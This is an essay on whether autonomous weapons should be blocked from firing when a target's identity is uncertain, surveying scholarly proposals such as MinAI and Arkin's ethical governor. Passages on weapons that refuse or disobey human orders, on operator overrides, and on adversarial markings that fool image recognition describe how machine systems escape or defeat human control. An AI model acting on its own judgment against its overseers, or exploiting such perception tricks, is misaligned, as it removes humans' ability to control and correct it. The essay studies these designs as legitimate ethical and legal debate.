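# Should autonomous weapons be blocked from firing when the target's identity is uncertain, whoever has authorized the strike?

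## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have long used simple versions, mainly against incoming missiles and enemy radars. Some newer ones use cameras and image-recognition software, and their designers can program them not to fire when the software cannot identify what or whom the weapon is about to hit. Lawyers, engineers, military officers and campaigners disagree about whether a weapon should have such a block, how much certainty it should require, and whether an operator or a commander may lift it.

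A loitering drone circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives on it and explodes. Suppose one is patrolling a road that farmers use, some way behind the front, and finds a pickup truck. Its software classifies the truck as military with 80 per cent confidence. A commander approved strikes on military vehicles in the area that morning, but nobody is watching the drone's camera now. What should happen next? The drone could attack on the basis of the commander's approval, hold off, or send someone a picture and wait for a reply. Or perhaps nobody should have sent such a drone over that road.

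The truck is hypothetical, but similar drones exist. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even when jamming has cut the radio link, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### Which weapons the question covers

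The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US forces, provides the standard American definition. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

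*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has nearly the same definition and describes how these weapons work. Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or radio signals. The weapon compares these readings with a generalized "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who switches the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Weapons without artificial intelligence, such as landmines, can also meet this definition.

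A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, can leave every decision about targets and force to a human operator, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. A pilot who came across the pickup would look at it on a screen and choose whether to fire. With a semi-autonomous drone, an operator would select the pickup and the drone would chase it. With an autonomous drone, the operator may learn of the pickup only after the explosion.

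Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. If a program marks the truck on an analyst's screen, a person still has to select it and send a weapon. The ICRC treats such tools as a separate subject. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it fuses the sensor feeds, selects the targets and decides when to strike. That argument has some force, because a person who approves every recommendation in two seconds adds little to the decision. Still, the question of whether to block firing is most pressing when no person reviews the software's output before the weapon strikes.

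The same hardware can count as autonomous or not, depending partly on the rules its users adopt. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can step in. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call to engage or abort each time the drone identifies a potential target. A block on firing is one rule that users can adopt by writing it into the machine, and it can apply to some targets but not others.

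### What "identity" can mean

"The truck is military, 80 per cent" could be an answer to any of several questions, and a machine can do well on one of them while having almost no information for answering another.

One uncertainty is whose side the target is on. Aircraft and some vehicles carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, and a correct answer identifies them as friendly. If there is no answer, the target could be an enemy, a friendly vehicle with a broken transponder, or a farmer who has never owned one.

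Another question is what type of object the target is. Image recognition is most reliable here, and the software may be almost certain that it is looking at a pickup truck of a particular make. For some targets, knowing the type is nearly enough to establish that they are lawful. The ICRC counts missiles, military radars and warships as military objectives "by nature", meaning that an object of that type is military whatever it is doing. The Israeli Harpy drone, which was hunting radar emitters in the early 1990s, could rely on this. But a pickup truck is a civilian object that becomes a lawful target only through its use or intended purpose, for instance if fighters are carrying ammunition in it, and recognizing the make does not show what the truck is carrying.

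Identity can also mean legal status, which is what matters under the law of war. The duty of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. The law protects some people and things on the enemy's side, such as an army ambulance or a soldier who is badly wounded or has raised his hands. A camera may show beyond dispute which side the soldier is on but fail to show that he is wounded or surrendering, which would make shooting him a crime. Status can also change within seconds, so an assessment that was correct at launch may be wrong by the time the weapon arrives.

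Finally, identity can mean which named individual the target is. A face-recognition match might establish that a wanted militia leader is in the passenger seat, but not whether he has just surrendered or who the children in the back are.

A similar problem arises with objects. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to destroy a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones may identify each tank they find as an enemy tank without being able to tell whether it belongs to the formation the commander approved attacking.

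A rule about "uncertain identity" must therefore specify which kind of uncertainty it covers. Uncertainty about legal status is the most defensible choice, since a mistake about status is what turns a strike into an attack on a civilian. Legal status is also what sensors are least able to determine. If the drone's 80 per cent measures only how closely the truck resembles vehicles that the enemy is known to drive, it is an estimate of the truck's type and side, not of the chance that the truck is a lawful target.

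### Authorization, override and abort

Authorization is permission to use force. An operator can give it for one target, a commander can give it for a class of targets or an area, and standing rules of engagement can give it in advance to everyone in a unit. A weapon still counts as autonomous when people set the terms in advance. The UN's expert group on these weapons, the CCW GGE on LAWS, took that view in a draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which includes systems for which a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

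The phrase "whoever has authorized the strike" covers two situations. In the first, the commander has approved strikes on military vehicles in general. That approval covers the truck on the road below the drone only if the truck is military, and it doesn't help establish whether it is. In the second, the commander looks at the picture and orders the destruction of this particular truck, the one by the bridge. The commander has then made a judgement about the target itself, possibly using information the drone lacks, such as an intercepted phone call. This makes the case for letting a human overrule the machine far stronger in the second situation.

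"Override" has two opposite uses. A U.S. Department of Defense directive uses it for *stopping* a weapon, describing operator-supervised systems whose operators can override them and end an attack. In the dispute over blocks, an override is a human act that lifts a block and lets the weapon fire, while stopping a weapon is called an abort.

A power to abort and a power to override are different safeguards, and they lead to different results if jamming cuts the link between the operator and the drone. If the operator supervises the drone with a power to abort, the drone attacks the truck because the operator can no longer stop it. If the drone instead has a block that only the operator can override, it holds fire because the operator can no longer permit the shot.

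Current US policy contains something like a block, but for other conditions. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time frame, geographic area and other operational constraints that its commander and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. That clause sets no figure for how certain the weapon must be about what it is attacking. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

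### Two ways to build a block

A machine-level block is a rule in the weapon or its fire-control software that prevents the weapon from firing when a stated condition holds, so its effect depends on how that condition is defined.

A *recognition block* stops the weapon from firing when its software recognises something protected. Engineers train the software on red cross emblems, ambulances, school buses and so on. Suppose the drone sent after the pickup has this block. The truck carries no emblem and resembles nothing on the list, so the block does not stop the drone, which attacks if an 80 per cent match to the target profile is enough. The system has worked as designed, but the truck may still belong to a farmer, because farmers, like most people, do not mark their trucks as civilian.

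A *confirmation block*, by contrast, stops the weapon from firing unless the software has confirmed a lawful target. If confirmation requires 95 per cent confidence, the drone does not fire at the truck, because the software is only 80 per cent confident.

The two designs fail in opposite directions. Mud on a red cross, poor light or a model of ambulance missing from the training data will each defeat a recognition block, and the weapon then fires at what it has failed to recognise. The same mud and poor light make a confirmation block more likely to stop the weapon, though this also lets some real military trucks escape. A more sensitive recognition block will stop the weapon for fainter traces of a red cross, but as long as it works from a list, it will still allow fire on an unmarked pickup. A promise that a weapon "will not fire on protected sites" is therefore much weaker than a promise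 that it will fire only on confirmed military ones. A designer can install both blocks in the same weapon.

Either kind of block can be absolute, meaning nobody can lift it during an operation, or overridable, meaning a designated person can. That person might compare the drone's picture with other intelligence and then release the weapon. In doing so, they select the individual target, so for that shot the weapon works much like a semi-autonomous one.

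Here, an "absolute" block is one that nobody can override during an operation, though it can still be changed back at base. If a commander has the confirmation level lowered to 60 per cent before take-off, the drone will now attack the truck without anyone having overridden the block. An absolute block with a low confirmation level can therefore permit more attacks than an overridable block with a high one.

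### Why the rule needs a threshold

Read literally, a ban on firing "whenever identity is uncertain" would forbid nearly every shot. Recognition software outputs probabilities, and a camera image taken from a moving drone rarely justifies a probability of one. Human gunners are not certain either. The Pentagon's directive rules out the literal reading for US weapons. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets".

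Any workable block needs a certainty threshold, the estimated probability of a lawful target below which the block stays on. If the software gives a truck a score of 80 per cent, the drone holds fire at a threshold of 95 per cent and attacks at 75. If that score is accurate, which is a large assumption about present-day software, then out of 100 trucks with the same score, 80 are lawful targets and 20 are not. Attacking all of them would result in 20 wrongful engagements. Sparing them all would result in 80 wrongful holds, each a failure to fire at a lawful target, plus any harm those targets go on to do.

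On an expected-harm calculation, anyone who sets a threshold for firing is also judging how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *E* the harm of a wrongful engagement and *H* the harm of a wrongful hold. The expected harm of firing is (1 − *p*) × *E*, and that of holding is *p* × *H*, so firing does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *E* / (*E* + *H*). If hitting a civilian truck is four times as bad as letting a military one escape, the threshold is 80 per cent, which is exactly the probability for our truck. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 95 per cent.

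Many lawyers would object to any such calculation, because the law of war has a doubt rule that presumes civilian status and does not call for a trade-off. *H* is also small for a truck carrying blankets and very large for one carrying a bomb towards a crowded checkpoint, so a single fixed threshold will suit some situations badly. The calculation also leaves out the option of looking again from a better angle, which a drone can do if it has fuel left.

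### Four answers and what divides them

Supporters of an absolute block want the weapon to hold fire below the threshold no matter who has ordered the strike. Supporters of an overridable block also want it to hold fire, but would let a designated person who answers for the result lift the block after examining the case. Those who favour the commander's judgement would have the weapon report the uncertainty and leave the decision to the officer whom the law already holds responsible, without software that can block the strike. Advocates of prohibition or confinement think the drone should not have been used to hunt pickup trucks at all. The ICRC, for example, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and would restrict the rest to limited kinds of target in places without civilians.

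Much of the disagreement is about what the law of war requires of an attacker who is in doubt, and whether a machine could meet that requirement. Some of it is technical. A confidence threshold of 95 per cent protects nobody if half the trucks the software rates at 95 per cent turn out to be civilian. The value of an override depends on how people behave under pressure, especially whether an officer who lifts a block is right more often than the block was. All four camps also have to account for the soldiers and civilians whom a truck may go on to harm if it is spared.

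## The case for a block that no order can lift

When a commander orders a strike on the pickup truck, the order does not change who is inside. If they are farmers, killing them is as wrong after the order as before it. An argument for an absolute block can start there and go on in four steps:

1. Attacking a person whom nobody has shown to be a lawful target wrongs that person.
2. An order to attack adds no information about who the target is.
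3. People will lift a block mostly under pressure, when their judgement is at its worst.
4. So the block should bind everyone, including the commander.

Only a confirmation block would satisfy this argument, since a recognition block does not require anyone to show that the target is lawful.

### How certain an attacker has to be

Few people would defend shooting someone on a guess, but it is hard to say how much evidence is enough. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Haque asks how certain a soldier must be that someone is a combatant before attacking. Haque criticises what he calls the "Balancing Approach", under which the required certainty varies with military and humanitarian considerations. A valuable enough target could then justify firing on thin evidence.

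In a seminar that Haque and Al-Hakim (2012) held under the same title, Haque objected that balancing ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. If the drone destroys a farmer's truck, the attacker has killed the farmer, but if it spares a military truck whose fighters later kill a soldier, the attacker has failed to prevent a death that others caused. Many moral philosophers think the killing is worse and that one death therefore does not simply cancel out the other. Haque therefore proposes a minimum certainty that soldiers must reach before they use deadly force at all.

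That supports a floor, though not necessarily a high one. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, puts it at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. The article also argues that this floor already accounts for the difference between killing and letting die, so weighing that difference again above the floor would count it twice. It adds that the difference deserves little weight anyway when combatants owe special duties to one another. If "more likely than not" is enough, the drone may attack our truck at 80 per cent, and an absolute block would protect farmers from little more than wild guesses. Anyone who wants the block to stop this strike has to defend a much higher threshold.

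The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that a fixed threshold can work. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) concludes that a standard like the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces "insurmountable obstacles". He sees more promise in fitting moral constraints into decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability.

Under the formula *E* / (*E* + *H*), the right threshold can vary widely from one truck to the next. Suppose a civilian truck would have two farmers in it, and killing an innocent person counts as ten times as bad as failing to prevent a death. The harm of a wrongful engagement, *E*, is then 20. If sparing a military truck would lead to one death, *H* is 1 and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If the military truck is carrying a bomb that would kill 30 people at a checkpoint, *H* is 30 and the threshold drops to 20/50, or 40 per cent. Someone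 who gives heavy weight to the prohibition on killing can therefore still arrive at a threshold below 50 per cent.

Lazar's work elsewhere gives some support to a block. He argues that how wrong a killing is depends partly on risk, including the risk that the person killed had done nothing to lose their protection against being killed. On this view, a commander who kills a farmer on poor evidence wrongs him more seriously than one who had excellent evidence and was unlucky.

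A supporter of an absolute block can accept that the right threshold varies and still want a fixed rule. The drone cannot detect whether the truck carries blankets or a bomb, so someone would have to estimate the odds, probably in a hurry and while wanting to fire. But the case for the block then depends less on the ethics of killing than on how far we can trust the people who would make the exceptions.

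### Whether an order is evidence

The commander's general approval that morning adds no information about the truck, but an order to destroy this particular truck sometimes does. How much it adds depends on how the commander picks targets. An 80 per cent probability that the truck is a lawful target means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the commander has intercepted phone calls, and that he orders strikes on 90 per cent of the military trucks he considers and 10 per cent of the civilian ones. His order is then nine times as likely if the truck is military, so the odds rise to 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent, which is above a 95 per cent threshold. If he instead orders strikes on 40 per cent of the civilian trucks, the odds rise only to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and the drone should still hold fire.

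Both calculations assume that the commander has information the drone lacks. If he is looking at the same blurred picture, they count the same evidence twice. A general's order is better evidence than a lieutenant's only if the general knows more or judges better.

So the premise is false as a general claim about orders, and its supporters can defend only the weaker claim that commanders' information is often worse than they think. Just Security recounts an investigation that supports this weaker claim, in which the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined more than 100 airstrikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. One strike in five killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead had been near a legitimate target, but in many other cases the cause seemed to be flawed or outdated intelligence that mistook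 civilians for combatants. This shows that the commander's extra intelligence can itself cause the mistake. It doesn't show that a drone's camera would have done better, since a camera may show a family's house without showing who lives there.

One fix would be to let the commander send the drone evidence but not orders. He would enter the intercepted call, and the software would raise its estimate. But somebody has to decide how much the call should raise the estimate, and an officer who wants the shot can enter a large number, which in practice overrides the block. The designers could instead accept only evidence that the software can verify, such as a track from a second sensor. That keeps the block absolute, but the drone will sometimes not fire on a truck that the commander has good reason to think is military.

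### Whether pressure makes overrides worse

People will use an override when the block has stopped the weapon from firing and they badly want it to shoot, often because their own soldiers are in danger. Fear, anger and haste are likely to affect some of those decisions.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard propose software that would look for revenge or self-preservation behind an order. They suggest that such checks aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988 might have detected the identification signal of Iran Air Flight 655 and prevented the warship from shooting the airliner down. The example fits the argument well because the crew misidentified the aircraft even though the evidence was available. But it is only one case, and we can only guess what the software would have done.

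How well people decide under such pressure is an empirical question. A frightened officer who lifts the block to save a patrol under fire may still be right. The relevant comparison is between letting officers decide and keeping the block in place in the cases where it has stopped a shot, when the software has, by its own measure, failed to identify the target. Even if officers did badly in those cases, a milder rule, such as requiring a second officer's consent, might prevent enough of the bad overrides. The claim about pressure justifies an absolute block only if such measures fail.

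### Minimally-just AI

The closest published proposal is "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, from the Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), they ask why a weapon with an advanced seeker should not identify a red cross and abort an ordered strike. They mean this for existing weapons as much as future ones. The incidents they hope to prevent include a missile strike on a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as an unexpected passenger train crosses it.

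A MinAI weapon receives its target through the ordinary targeting process. If it then detects something protected in the target area, simple hard-coded software called the "suppressor" stops the attack, and the weapon follows a failsafe instruction instead. The protected categories include emblems such as the red cross, places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight. People could surrender by, for example, switching on a beacon.

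Galliott and Scholz describe no way for a human to lift the suppressor during a strike, and they describe the weapon as able to disobey an order. But planners can exempt a target before launch, because the suppressor reacts only to the *unexpected* presence of something protected, and the planners decide what to expect. If they know that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store, they can send the weapon anyway, and the system keeps a log for later review.

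Galliott and Scholz contrast their design, MinAI, with "maximally-just" AI, which would reason about everything that is ethically permissible. Their example is the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that checks proposed lethal actions against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a system has to judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They think this takes complicated logic and creates more chances of a fatal error when interests conflict. MinAI only needs to detect things on a short forbidden list. They concede that some are harder to detect than others, but argue that engineers could start with existing technology, whereas more ambitious reasoning might need computers too large or expensive for a disposable weapon.

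Galliott and Scholz also answer the objection that an enemy could fool the software. Fighters who hide behind a false red cross commit perfidy, a violation of the law of war, and Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. A subtler trick is to paint over an emblem with marks that look like weathering to a person but defeat the software. In one experiment they discuss, researchers altered stop signs this way, and image-recognition software classified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. A second team ran the same signs through software that first located the sign in the scene and then classified it, and it identified all of them correctly. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a trick that works from every angle, at every range and in every light is hard to imagine, though they call for more research. Road signs are a limited test, however, because neither experiment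 tested whether someone could hide a muddy emblem from a diving drone.

In the conference version of *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott claim that MinAI "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action to harm protected persons". But MinAI is a recognition block, and nothing about the farmers in the unmarked pickup would trigger it, though they are protected persons too.

Scholz and Galliott could reply that MinAI adds a check to normal targeting, and that somebody should already have established that the truck is military. That is a fair answer for a guided bomb aimed at a chosen bridge, but not for the loitering drone, which finds its own targets, because nobody examined the truck before the drone did. MinAI would be useful on almost any weapon, but it does not cover cases in which the machine cannot identify its target.

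If a weapon relies only on protective signs to decide whom to spare, it could even make things worse for unmarked civilians, because they may be left to show that they are not targets when the attacker should have to show that they are. The British non-profit Article 36 warns of a similar effect in zones that armed forces set aside for autonomous weapons, where this burden may shift to the people found there.

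### Machines that refuse, and soldiers who refuse

Grimal and Pollard's proposal is closer to a confirmation block. Their software, meant for more capable future machines, would first authenticate an order, then check whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the attack is proportionate and whether the attacker has taken the practicable precautions to spare civilians. If the order passed, the software would compare it with the wider law and with national doctrine, repeating the checks as circumstances changed. Galliott and Scholz want to avoid this full legal reasoning, but Grimal and Pollard say the machine should operate as though it were a military lawyer.

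A machine that refuses an order because it fails a check may still accept a similar one. In a "passive refusal", the machine reports the problem to the person who gave the order and lets them give a similar order. In an "active refusal", it rejects the order immediately but will still accept similar ones. Only a "preventative refusal" includes safeguards against similar orders. Grimal and Pollard think the most likely first step is to refuse and ask for clarification, and they see no need for anything stronger in their example of a fighter pilot in a dogfight. If a commander can repeat the order, the block is closer to one that can be overridden.

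Grimal and Pollard's article starts by comparing the weapon to a soldier, who must refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, whatever the rank of the person giving it. If we expect that of a frightened nineteen-year-old, there is little reason to build a weapon that will obey anyone. In some respects a machine is better placed to refuse, because it doesn't face the pressures that Grimal and Pollard say make soldiers hesitate to do so, including the threat of court-martial, loyalty to the group and the fear that their peers will call them cowards.

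A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders covers clear cases, but the dispute over blocks is about doubtful ones. States draw the line in different places, and Grimal and Pollard find that German practice allows refusal more widely than American practice does. Still, an order to hit a truck that is 80 per cent likely to be military is not plainly unlawful, as an order to shoot prisoners is. A soldier who received it might ask for another look, or might fire. A block that no order can lift would therefore hold the machine to a stricter standard than the law on orders sets for the soldier, and that needs its own justification. One possible justification is that no one on board the drone will die if it waits, although people elsewhere may.

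The comparison also fails when the weapon is confident enough to fire. A soldier can decline to shoot someone whom the law allows him to kill. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI cites the "naked soldiers" in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, stories of soldiers who face enemies they may lawfully shoot. A soldier may spare such an enemy out of compassion or on a whim, but an autonomous weapon leaves no room for that choice. A block makes the drone hold fire when the target's identity is uncertain, but it doesn't protect a correctly identified man whom a human might have spared.

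Arthur Holland Michel raises a different worry in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*. He notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that the ability to refuse would make them less objectionable. He argues that preventing a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to comply with it. If a weapon does not carry out a commander's unlawful order, the commander has still not chosen to follow the law. This hardly matters for the people in the truck, who are alive either way. It matters more for how armies behave over time, since a commander who expects the software to catch his mistakes may check less carefully before giving the next order.

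### Who holds the position

None of these writers defends the full position, a confirmation block that no order can lift.

| Writers | What they support | Where they stop short of the full position |
|---|---|---|
| Haque | A minimum certainty before a soldier uses deadly force | The duty falls on soldiers; the article is not a proposal for weapon software |
| Galliott and Scholz | A weapon that can disobey an order when it perceives something protected | It is a recognition block, and planners can exempt a target before launch |
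| Grimal and Pollard | Software that rejects an order unless the target passes as military | The order-giver can usually try again |
| Article 36 | A presumption that a person is protected when in doubt | It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, not fit them with a block |

### Whether the block only moves the decision

If a drone holds fire when it is 94 per cent confident of the target's identity and attacks at 95, somebody chose that threshold. A critic can say that the absolute block still leaves the decision to fallible people, because it moves the decision from a commander who can see the target to the official who set the threshold and will never see it.

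Article 36 makes a related objection to autonomous weapons in general, arguing that the law concerns the reasons of those who plan or decide on an attack, rather than those of sensor technicians or program designers, and that nobody should constrain a commander by fixing decisions in algorithms beforehand. The objection is stronger against software that fires than against software that holds fire, because software that fires can kill someone no human has considered. Even so, a fixed threshold prevents the commander from acting on what he learns later.

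Supporters of the block should admit that it moves the decision from the officer ordering a strike to the official who sets the threshold for certainty, and argue that the decision is better made there. The official has no soldiers under fire when she chooses the threshold and no grudge against anyone in the area. She can test it on thousands of recorded cases and show it to lawyers, and investigators can later find out who approved it. But she knows nothing about the particular target, and her mistakes do more damage. If she sets the threshold too low, she causes bad strikes wherever the drones fly, whereas an officer who wrongly lifts a block causes one.

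She may not be free of pressure either. An army that is losing has a strong reason to lower the certainty threshold. A weapon's suppliers can also set limits, but those last only as long as the customer accepts them. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use of its products, one of which ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the decision as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That dispute was over a company's terms of use, not a certainty threshold, but a threshold that a ministry can change at will is no more secure.

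Unless a rule limits who may change its settings, the block would bind officers in the field but not the general who sets the threshold, who could simply lower it. To bind everyone, the authority to change the settings would have to lie outside the chain of command that wants the strikes, perhaps in legislation or a treaty.

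## The case for a block that an accountable human can lift

Suppose the officer who wants the pickup truck destroyed has intercepted a call in which the driver talks about the ammunition he is carrying. An absolute block would still prevent the strike, but an overridable one would let a designated person allow it and answer for the result.

The most detailed design of this kind is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and his colleagues developed at Georgia Tech. The US Army Research Office funded it with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype in 2009. A companion program, the "responsibility advisor", shows operators what they are answerable for and handles any override.

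### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Its name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, 2016, first published in 2012). When the robot's controller proposes to shoot, the governor either lets the command through or replaces it, usually with no action, and notifies the operator.

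The weapon's perception software assigns each detected object a class, *p*, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a value, *λ*, for how certain it is of that class. Before the mission, somebody sets a threshold, *τ*, for each class. If *λ* is below *τ*, the weapon does not attack, which makes the governor a confirmation block. Because the classes are combatant and non-combatant, *λ* ought to measure certainty about the target's legal status.

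The governor also holds a set of rules, which Arkin and his colleagues call constraints. Each is either a prohibition or an obligation, with a description in plain English, a logical formula for the software and a marker that shows whether it is active. One example prohibits an attack if the software has identified the target and it is close to a cultural landmark. The laws of war are stored in a "long-term memory" because they rarely change. They supply only prohibitions. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are stored in a "short-term memory". They can add prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission area, and supply all the obligations, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys.

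A system for restraining weapons can include obligations to attack. These obligations also restrain the weapon, because it may fire only at targets that somebody has specifically told it to attack, even when it would be legally allowed to fire at others.

The published algorithm puts these checks in a fixed order:

1. The loop runs only while the weapon has authorization to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility.
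2. The software checks whether its certainty about the target reaches the threshold.
3. It checks every active prohibition, and a single violation rules out the shot.
4. It looks for at least one active obligation to attack this target.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians and buildings, and the weapon fires only if the search succeeds.

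In the pickup truck's case, the certainty is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.95. The loop runs because the commander approved strikes on military vehicles that morning and the operator accepted responsibility. The truck then fails the second check, so the software never reaches the prohibitions or the obligation to attack. The drone reports its status and the loop starts again.

The software recalculates the evidence on every pass, so the result can change. Arkin and his colleagues suggest that a robot could manoeuvre to improve its certainty, which fits Arkin's wider claim that a machine can wait because it has no life to protect. Suppose the drone flies lower and its certainty rises to 0.97. There is no hospital or cemetery nearby, so no prohibition applies. If the commander's approval is stored in short-term memory as an obligation to attack military vehicles, the drone then chooses a weapon.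 But if the rules of engagement list only tanks and convoys, a lone pickup matches neither, and the drone does not attack it, even at 0.97 certainty that it is military.

The commander's general approval therefore matters in two ways, as a condition for running the loop and as an obligation to attack. The intercepted phone call could matter at the certainty check, because the design allows intelligence from the wider military network to update the certainty figure. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan had not settled how to do this, though they expected the method to be probabilistic. Until somebody settles it, an officer who has the call needs another way to get the drone to fire.

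### What people can change beforehand

The simplest way is to lower the threshold before take-off, so that nobody has to lift the block. People can also switch off individual constraints for a mission, and the governor then doesn't check them. That would not help with the truck, because it fails before the software checks any constraint.

Changing the stored laws of war is harder and requires "two-key permission", meaning that two people must authorize the change. This makes it hard for one angry officer to delete the ban on attacking hospitals. It does much less to protect farmers in an unmarked pickup, because their safety depends on the threshold, an ordinary mission setting. If the aim is to protect people whom the software cannot identify, changes to the threshold need two-person approval at least as much as changes to the stored laws do.

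### What the operator has to accept

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a system meant to help people understand the responsibility they are accepting before the weapon leaves. The operator logs in with her name, military ID number and the date of her last training, then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The software shows her each obligation to attack, one at a time, with a plain explanation and related cases from the news, and she has to accept each one. It also shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

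The explanations must cover how the weapon identifies a target as a combatant, why attacking it is militarily necessary and how the weapon will keep the force proportionate. The operator of our drone would know what she was signing for if she were told that it attacks at 95 per cent certainty and that, if the score is accurate, about one in 20 trucks with that score will be civilian.

### Lifting the block and stopping the weapon

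Arkin and his colleagues use "override" for a human decision either to allow a weapon to fire or to stop it. An operator acting alone can immediately stop a weapon that is about to fire. Arkin described this to Communications of the ACM as a big red button that says "don't shoot".

Overriding the governor after it has blocked a shot takes longer. The screen lists each prohibition that the shot would violate, with the reasons, and the operator must tick off each prohibition. Two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, must then enter codes. Their messages must arrive separately, in the right order and from outside the weapon. The system then notifies lawyers and higher authorities, including international ones in one version. Arkin hopes this will discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

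An "exclusive or" combines the operator's override with the governor's decision, so an override turns a refusal into permission and permission into a refusal. Taken literally, this is dangerous, because the governor keeps recalculating. Suppose the drone is diving on the truck at 97 per cent certainty and the operator presses the red button to stop the attack. A second later the drone gets a better view and its certainty drops to 90 per cent. The governor now refuses permission, but the override is still on and reverses that refusal. Unless something else in the software intervened, the signal she sent to stop the attack would now permit it. A working weapon would need separate commands for firing and stopping.

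A deeper problem is that Arkin and colleagues justify the override with an argument for breaking the laws of war. It comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks a leader may do so only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and must then bear the guilt. A commander in that position agrees that the law forbids the shot, and fires anyway. The officer with the intercepted call says instead that the truck is a lawful target and the drone doesn't have enough information to recognise it. That is a much better reason for lifting a block, because he is correcting the machine's evidence rather than asking for an exception to the law.

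The proposed warnings suit the commander's case better than the officer's. They are based on prohibitions that the shot would violate, or on the lack of any obligation to attack. A truck that fails only the certainty check may trigger neither warning, so the operator could see an empty list of violations. To use the system for doubtful targets, a designer would have to add a different screen. It could show the certainty and the threshold, and require the officer to state what information he has that the drone lacks, so that investigators could later check whether the phone call existed.

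Arkin and colleagues, who produced the best-known design for a block that a human can override, were unsure about including the power to fire. They warn that it could lead to atrocities, say they do not generally recommend it and add that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". Without it, the weapon could err only on the side of not firing, and the block would be absolute. Their concerns are therefore an argument for an absolute block. That argument is weaker when the officer has real evidence about the truck, but an officer who wants revenge could also falsely claim to have intercepted a call.

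Arkin's later accounts do not settle the matter. His interview with Communications of the ACM describes the power to fire and does not suggest dropping it. His chapter in a 2017 collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), describes the governor again but does not mention overrides. He has been open to persuasion on the wider question of a ban. Arkin (2013), a statement posted that year but written before his 2009 book on the governor appeared, calls the use of robots as weapons largely inevitable but accepts that public discussion might lead to an outright ban. Some supporters of a ban think designs like his make the weapons look more acceptable than they are.

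### What the prototype was tested on

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs, using their laboratory's MissionLab software. They describe two scenarios in detail.

In one scenario, enemy fighters gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside a zone where the drone is allowed to attack. The drone's controller proposes an attack, but the governor stops it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The scenario is based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a Taliban funeral.

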